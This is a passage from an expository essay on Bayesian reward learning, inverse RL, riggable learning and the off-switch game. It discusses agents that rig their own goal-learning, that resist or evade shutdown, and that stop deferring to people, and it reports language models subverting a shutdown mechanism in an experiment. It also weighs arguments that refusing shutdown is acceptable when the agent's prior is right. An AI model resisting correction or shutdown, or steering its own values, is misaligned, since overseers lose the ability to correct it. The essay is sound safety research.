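Their experiments support both the method and the importance of the prior. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian learning with a uniform prior recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. If the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, that earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, although nobody had stated that prior. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states did significantly better than the uniform or normal prior. The improvement came from knowledge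 about the game, such as the fact that a locked door stops mattering once one has the treasure.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same combination of prior and demonstrations, and tries to extend it to larger problems. It notes that some other work makes the calculation manageable by discarding much of the posterior's information about uncertainty.

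### Candidates that predict the same evidence

Bayes' rule for two candidates u and v can be written as a ratio:

P(u | e) / P(v | e) = P(u) / P(v) × P(e | u) / P(e | v).

If every possible piece of evidence is equally likely under both candidates, the last fraction is always 1, and the ratio of their weights never changes. If u starts with a weight of zero, it stays at zero. A very small positive weight is less serious because evidence can raise it. A candidate that starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of a rival's weight catches up after 1,000 answers that are each twice as likely under it as under the rival.

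Candidates that predict the same behaviour can still recommend different actions in a new situation. Suppose the customer has her own workshop, where she can either make a staple, which is worth 0.7 to her, or cut a piece of wire and then press it into a clip. Candidate A assigns 1 to pressing and 0 to cutting. Candidate B assigns 1 to cutting, 0 to pressing, and −1 to throwing the cut wire away. Under both, making a clip is worth 1 in total, and cutting wire and throwing it away is worth 0, so they predict the same choices at every step.

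The agent's own cutter is worse and ruins half the wire, leaving nothing to press or throw away. Cutting is now worth 0.5 on candidate A and 1 on candidate B, while a staple is worth 0.7 on both. If the agent gives A a weight of q, cutting is worth 1 − 0.5q on average, so the agent cuts wire when q is below 0.6 and makes staples when it is above. The weight q stays at its prior value however long the agent watches her.

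Researchers call the change from A to B potential shaping. It adds reward when a person reaches a certain stage and subtracts the same amount when they leave. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimation method can separate reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, so researchers have to choose one by convention. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a standard model of noisy choice, that behaviour determines the reward function except for potential shaping and changes to rewards in situations the person never reaches. The result assumes that actions keep the same effects, so the agent would soon learn whether A or B was right by watching the customer use the bad cutter.

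Another response is to put no prior on the remaining candidates. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of reward functions that fit the feedback the feasible set. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member and act as if it were correct. They instead minimise the worst-case loss over the set.

With the bad cutter, cutting wire loses 0.2 if A is right, and making staples loses 0.3 if B is right. An agent that may randomise should cut wire with probability 0.6, which limits the expected loss to 0.12 under either candidate. Lazzati and Metelli use this 0.12 to measure how uninformative the feedback is for the task, and designers can use it to tell when they need more evidence. But choosing actions this way is minimax regret, which ignores how probable A and B are and depends on their scales.

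### Values and the way a person pursues them

Under the customer's choice rule, she tends to choose what she likes more. Suppose instead that she tends to choose what she likes less, so the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus. Three clips and one staple then give a mean of −1.5.

An agent could give weight c to the hypothesis that she is contrary and 1 − c to the other hypothesis. Under a flat prior on d, or any prior that treats d and −d alike, her choices are equally likely under both hypotheses. Therefore c never changes, and the expected difference is 1.5 × (1 − 2c). This is 1.2 when c = 0.1 and 0 when c = 0.5, in which case the agent has learned nothing it can use.

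In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) call the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

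The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot help. Choosing a cautious policy cannot protect the agent either, because for any policy there is a reward function on which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this fails when the hypotheses are pairs of a planner and a reward function. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it.

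1. Anyone who has a pair can work out the behaviour with a short extra program, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. Given the behaviour, a short program can construct pairs that nobody would accept. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from a fixed habit. In another, the person's only goal at each moment is to do whatever they in fact do. In a third, the person wants the opposite of that and always picks the worst action.
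3. These pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to say how strongly each bias affects each decision. That takes information beyond the behaviour itself, so the pair is probably longer.

Steps 1 to 3 hold in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though one could invent a language in which they fail. Step 4 is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A reasonable pair would have to specify why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person. This makes the conjecture plausible. If the reasonable pair takes, for example, 50 more bits to describe than one of the unacceptable pairs, a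 simplicity prior gives the reasonable pair about 10¹⁵ times less weight.

Even without step 4, any reasonable pair has a rival of similar length in which both the planner and the reward function are reversed. If the two have equal weight, their reward functions cancel in the average, and the agent is indifferent between all actions even after learning everything about the person's behaviour. If the reasonable pair is 3 bits shorter, it has 8/9 of the two pairs' total weight, and the average still favours the same actions as the reasonable reward function. But the choice of programming language can shift the difference in length by a few bits in either direction, and that choice is a weak basis for deciding whether people want what they seem to want.

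People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and propose building such assumptions into machines. A modest one, that people are seldom contrary, would settle the sign of d but not the finer questions about bias.

### The choice of likelihood

Armstrong argues in the post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use until someone says how to update it, and that the updating rule "contains almost the entirety of the problem". A common rule assumes that people know their own reward function and pursue it with random errors. If an agent using this rule gives someone heroin and the person asks for more, the agent concludes that the person values heroin. An updating rule also has to define who counts as the person, or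 brain surgery that changes someone's choices might count as a way of satisfying their preferences. Armstrong recommends a joint prior over what people want and how they behave, since a prior over preferences alone doesn't specify how the two are related.

Armstrong is right that much depends on the rule, which affects the estimated size of d as well as its sign. If the agent assumes that the customer is twice as reliable, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−2d)), the same four choices give a mean of 0.75 instead of 1.5. An agent that assumed equal reliability everywhere would think that someone who chose stationery carefully and medicine in a hurry cared more about stationery. But "almost the entirety" overstates the rule's effect, because the four normal priors in the table all used the same rule, and their estimates after three clips ranged from 0.92 to 80.7.

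### Agents that steer their own learning

A Bayesian agent with a fixed prior cannot expect to move its weights in a direction it chooses. If action a produces evidence e with probability P(e | a), then for every candidate u,

Σₑ P(e | a) P(u | e, a) = P(u),

provided that the action itself is no evidence about u. A question may raise or lower the weight of u, but the average over the possible answers is the present weight. Armstrong calls this property conservation of expected ethics.

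Under a hand-written updating rule, an agent's expected future weights on its possible goals may differ from its current weights. Suppose that Armstrong's cake-or-death agent, which can produce either one cake or three deaths, can predict that anyone it asks will say that cakes are right. If its rule changes the weights only when it hears an answer, it gains by not asking, because it then keeps a weight of one half on causing deaths, the easier goal. It therefore causes three deaths. A proper Bayesian would have changed its weights as soon as it could predict the answer. Armstrong adds that expected and current weights must also match conditional on every fact. Otherwise an agent could keep its average weights fixed and still arrange for the right goal to be whichever one turns out to be easier.

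*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can learn but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whatever it chooses, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent chooses to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is easy.

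In the paper's main experiment, an agent in a small grid decides between two careers by asking a parent. Collecting money is worth 10 if banking is right, and collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is right. Each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent gives each career a weight of one half until it asks, and then becomes certain of the first answer it hears. A second agent takes the right career to be whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, and uses anything it already knows about her answer. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

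| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its actual score | Score of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each combination equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

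In the first row, the standard agent already knows what each parent will say, but still walks to the mother to make banking its goal. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 on both reward functions. The paper proves that for every riggable learning process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the best plan by the agent's own standard is certain to do worse than another plan on all of them.

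One critic of Armstrong's post replied that such behaviour arises only if designers separate the part of the system that estimates rewards from the part that acts. If a single agent maximises expected reward under its prior, and the true reward function stays fixed, it cannot gain by rigging what it learns. The equation above supports the critic, but it does not remove the danger in the heroin example. If an agent treats requests for heroin as proof of a lasting preference, and can predict that the person will make them, it already believes that the person values heroin and will supply the drug without manipulating its own learning.

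The second agent on the grid illustrates a general remedy, which is to define the right goal by what would have happened under some fixed course of action. The paper's example is an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the instruction itself. If its goal is instead what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a new instruction. Designers must then specify in advance what counts as an answer and whose answer counts. According to the paper, a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

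## Deferring to people and accepting shutdown under a prior over utilities

An agent that is uncertain about its utility function but expects no further evidence acts on its average utility function, so uncertainty alone does not make it cautious or willing to be corrected. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Michael Cohen therefore suggests that anyone who wants a cautious agent should ask how much the agent expects to learn.

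### What a question is worth

Cohen measures expected learning by how far the agent expects its weights to move:

Σₑ P(e) Σᵤ P(u | e) log [P(u | e) / P(u)],

where e runs over the evidence that might arrive. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a reliable answer about two equally likely candidates carries one bit.

In the workshop, an agent with q = 0.5 that cannot ask makes the mixture and scores 0.6. If the owner knows which product matters and always tells the truth, an agent that asks first can make the right product and score 1, so asking is worth 0.4. In general, asking is worth 1 − max(q, 1 − q, 0.6). This is 0.4 for q between 0.4 and 0.6, but only 0.1 at q = 0.9 and 0.01 at q = 0.99. The agent asks first when the delay would lower its score by less than asking is worth.

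An answer can be informative but have no value to the agent. Suppose the owner is right only 80% of the time and the agent starts at q = 0.9. Her answer provides about 0.1 bits of information on average. But even if she says that staples matter, q falls only to 0.69, which is still above 0.6, so the agent makes clips whatever she says. Cohen's measure is a better guide to caution than uncertainty is, but the agent has a reason to wait only for evidence that could change its choice.

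The agent also eventually loses its reason to wait, because with finitely many candidate utility functions, the information it expects to gain over its whole future cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, which is one bit for two equally likely candidates. Cohen adds that the agent needs to understand the right utility function well by the time it has little left to learn.

### The off-switch game

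A person who switches a machine off also gives it evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an act whose utility for a person is U. She knows U, while the robot has only a prior over it and wants to maximise her utility. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing her, for a utility of U.
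- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can defer by proposing the act and waiting. She then either allows the act or switches the robot off.

A rational person allows the act exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than either, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some weight to both helpful and harmful values of U. For a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain over the better alternative is

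σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. The table gives some values for a prior with mean 1.

| Standard deviation | Probability that the act is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 1 | 1.000002 | 0.000002 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 46% | 1 | 4.51 | 3.51 |
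| 100 | 49.6% | 1 | 40.4 | 39.4 |

The robot defers in every row, but with a standard deviation of 0.25 it would stop deferring if waiting reduced utility by even 0.00001. When the prior has mean 0, the gain from deferring is about 0.4 standard deviations, so it grows without limit as the prior flattens.

A robot with a flat prior on U cannot compare acting with switching off, because the difference in expected utility is ∞ − ∞. It can rank deferring to the person above both, since deferring is never worse for any U. (This does not contradict the earlier result that a flat prior cannot rank any two gambles, because the outcome of deferring depends on what the person wants.) But the robot loses this ranking if asking the person lowers utility by even 0.01. Deferring is then worse than acting by 0.01 for every positive U, and the positive values have infinite weight, so the difference is again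 ∞ − ∞. Deferring is still the best option under every sufficiently wide normal prior with mean 0, but it cannot be ranked against acting under the flat prior that these priors approach.

The gain from deferring depends on a link between the person's decision and U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot thinks she allows the act with a fixed probability p, whatever U is, then her decision carries no information about U and deferring is worth pE[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

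### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who allows the act with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

This is the choice rule of the earlier customer with a parameter β added, and a larger β means more mistakes. For a normal prior whose mean is not 0, deferring beats the robot's best alternative exactly when

β < σ²/(2|μ|).

This limit follows from comparing acts of utility U and −U. When the mean is positive and β equals the limit, the prior density times the probability that she stops the act is the same for both, so the harm she prevents exactly balances the benefit she blocks. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.5, and at that β she wrongly stops an act worth 1 about 12% of the time. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, the limit is about 0.03, so the robot defers only to someone who is nearly always right.

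A robot should sometimes override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The danger is that a robot could be just as confident about overriding someone when it is wrong.

Designers could make the robot less confident. If its prior has a mean of 0, deferring is best for every β. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful. When it also receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, it performs best on average if its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. The loss in performance from making it defer more grows with the number of acts it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could use knowledge of human utility to build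 priors that inherently favour deferring.

Under the rule with β, mistakes become rare as the stakes rise. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers mistakes that don't become rarer. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and his prior on its utility for her is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40. If her answer always reflects what she wants, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking when ε is above about 1.2%. If he is more confident that she wants the hotel, with a uniform prior from −1 to 99, an error rate of about one in 10,000 is enough for him to book without asking.

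Rob may still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but he does not want to be bound by it. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, there is about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking gains 45 on average if she would like it and loses 5 on average if she would not, so it still has an expected utility of about 2.8. Neth concludes that a preference for learning does not guarantee deference, because deferring takes away the option of hearing a refusal and booking anyway.

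Even the preference for learning depends on assumptions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth objects that exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow that it might update wrongly, and should therefore refuse free information in some situations.

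Agents with sets of priors may also refuse to ask the owner. In the workshop with worse machines, the mixture scores 0.45. Suppose an agent there has q = 0.5, maximises its lowest expected score and cannot randomise. Without asking, it makes clips or staples and expects 0.5. If it has no idea how reliable the owner is, she could be always right, always wrong or anything in between, so after either answer q could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lowest expected score for both clips and staples is then 0, so the agent makes the mixture and gets 0.45, less than it expects without asking.

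Neth's examples show that an agent isn't guaranteed to defer, though it might still defer most of the time. An agent with a sensible prior may also be right to discount an unreliable answer. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to keep people safe without a carefully chosen prior, and the choice of prior matters again once answers can mislead the agent.

### Forced choices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a robot that learns a person's utility function from her choices between pairs of options, then decides whether to defer to her. A robot with no uncertainty about her utilities never defers if she makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, a version that kept only a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.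 Some apparent mistakes in people's choices, however, come from the way they are asked. If messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty does not defer even to a rational person.

A person can also look unreliable because she has more than one standard. Suppose a customer cares about durability and price, and a clip is better by 1 on durability while a staple is better by 1 on price. She has no settled way to weigh these, so the weight she gives durability varies between occasions, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She takes the clip whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 84% of the time. She has made no error, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will think she contradicts herself about one time in six. If the robot is also certain of her average weighting, it treats her choices of the staple as mistakes and stops deferring to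 her.

Developers commonly train chatbots on forced choices, in which a person must pick the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues would let the person say that neither is better, and would have the robot learn several utility functions. They prove that, in this setup, neither acting nor doing nothing beats deferring if the person is rational. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring had the highest expected utility. The robot may find that acting is better under one utility function and deferring is better under another, in which case, on their account, it stays undecided and takes no action.

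### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information about U, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. This possibility underlies an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI raised the objection in response to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley.

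Suppose the workshop's owner knows which product matters and can run the workshop by hand at 80% of the agent's output. An agent with q = 0.5 can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Make the mixture | 0.6 |
| Shut down and leave the workshop to the owner | 0.8 |
| Watch the owner until it knows which product matters, at a cost of 0.05, and then make that product | 0.95 |

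The agent would willingly shut down if it could not learn by watching. Since it can learn this way, it stays on, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. It foresees this from the start, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything. The ignorant agent described earlier, which expected to learn, avoided shutdown for the same reason, to keep its options open.

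Making the owner's behaviour uninformative, so that the agent cannot update, would probably not keep the agent willing to shut down. The agent is willing only if it expects her to do well under the correct utility function, and in that case her behaviour usually reveals which candidate is correct. She might act in a way that is fairly good under every remaining candidate, which would reveal little, but a more capable agent could probably find an action that is better under all of them.

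More detailed models of the person do not remove the difficulty:

- If the agent assumes that she is perfectly rational, knows her own utility function and knows that the agent is listening, it expects her to write the function out as a program. No real person can do that.
- If it assumes that she is unaware of it, it learns by watching her, and has a reason to stage moral dilemmas to see how she responds.
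- If it can examine her brain, it may predict her choices so well that it no longer needs to watch or consult her.
- If she is still learning what she values, it may keep her as a source of moral intuitions, or predict those as well.

In each case the agent treats the human as evidence about its candidate utility functions, but it has no reason to let her correct the rule it uses to interpret that evidence.

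Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already raised this point in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Among other things, it must not resist people who try to alter it or turn it off, must not deceive them, and must preserve their control over any new agents it builds. They imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The programmers expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a similar example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It may ask people which colours they like, but its prior gives it no reason to ask whether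 they want paperclips.

Defenders of utility uncertainty reply that these agents fail because their priors leave out the right utility function. If an agent's prior includes that function and the agent interprets evidence correctly, it is right by people's own standards when it expects to do better than they would. The workshop's owner gets 0.95 of what she wants if the agent stays on and 0.8 if it shuts down, so she loses nothing if it refuses to shut down.

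Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, is also unconvinced by the objection from fully updated deference. Shah worries instead about the prior and the likelihood. It seems hard to create a prior that is sure to include the right utility function. The probability of an observation under a given utility function is also arbitrary, not a fact about the world, so designers cannot be sure they have chosen it correctly. If those problems were solved, Shah would accept an agent that prevented people from shutting it down, as "aligned but not corrigible". The agent would not need to be perfect, since a household robot can do its job without finding the best cleaning schedule.

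The defenders are right that refusing shutdown does no harm when the agent's prior and likelihood are right, but people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the prior or likelihood is wrong. Evidence may not correct the error, since some candidate utility functions predict the same behaviour. Utility uncertainty could still be useful while the agent has much to learn and people know things that it cannot easily find out.

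### When the agent's values contain an error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error stops an agent from deferring to a person. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, the person has one of two equally likely utility functions. A risky action is worth 2 under one and −50 under the other, while a safe action is worth 1 under both. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the agent values the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty agent then prefers the risky action under both utility functions, so nothing it learns about the person can change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative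 expected value whatever the person recommends.

Adding a shutdown instruction does not help. The faulty agent may correctly learn which version holds, but it still calculates that shutdown is worth less than continuing. The theorem about deferring does not apply, because it assumes that the agent has a correct posterior over the person's values. Carey notes that a mistaken prior can cause the same problem. In the off-switch game, a robot that assigns no probability to negative values of U gains nothing by deferring, and acts immediately if deferring carries any penalty.

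If the programmers instead force the agent to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it takes the risky one. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal in a way that leaves nobody able to shut it down, it will do so.

Testing might not catch the error. One proposed safeguard lets the agent act on its own only after it has accurately predicted people's recommendations. Carey describes an agent that doesn't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It sees people repeatedly choose what it regards as a single action, so it predicts their choices perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the agent permanently ignores the instruction to do so.

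Carey would therefore rely on a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or evade it. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but does not give a design. Requiring such a module is reasonable because programmers can check one small module more easily than a prior over everything people might value.

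### What shutdown should be worth to the agent

Whether an agent leaves its shutdown button alone depends on how much it values shutdown, so the problem of scale arises again. Soares and colleagues combine a utility function for normal operation with a second one that applies after the button is pressed. Multiplying the second function by a positive constant does not change what the agent does after the press, but it can change whether the agent prefers that the button be pressed.

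Suppose that normal operation is worth 1, obeying a shutdown is worth c, and someone will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but doing either reduces the value of normal operation to 0.95. Lowering the probability increases the agent's expected utility if c is below about 0.89, and raising it does so if c is above about 1.01. If c is 1, the agent does neither.

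Carey finds this balance fragile. In one simple version of the rule, the agent values shutting down as much as it would have expected to value continuing from the point where people can press the button. If avoiding that point would leave the faulty agent slightly worse off, it goes there and people can shut it down. But it avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

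Benavoli and colleagues propose to rank plans first by whether they obey the current shutdown instruction, and to use the agent's other tasks only to break ties. This avoids two problems with adding a bonus for obedience to the value of the tasks. Enough tasks could outweigh a finite bonus, however large. If the bonus were infinite, all obedient plans would be equally good, so the agent could not choose among them.

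Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiment is evidence that shutdown can be a problem in practice, but it does not test the proposed solution, because those models have no explicit prior over utility functions.

Strict priority causes problems when results are uncertain. Under one of the earlier flat priors, any chance of a staple outweighed any number of clips. Likewise, if two plans differ even slightly in the probability that the agent will obey a later shutdown instruction, the agent chooses between them on that difference alone, regardless of how well each plan does its tasks. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar problem with a strict rule against killing, which could forbid driving because every journey carries some risk. They think shutdown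 is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can arrange a safe handover, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. This is a good answer for an instruction that someone has already given, but it is less convincing for an agent with long-term plans, since almost everything it does could slightly affect whether it obeys later.
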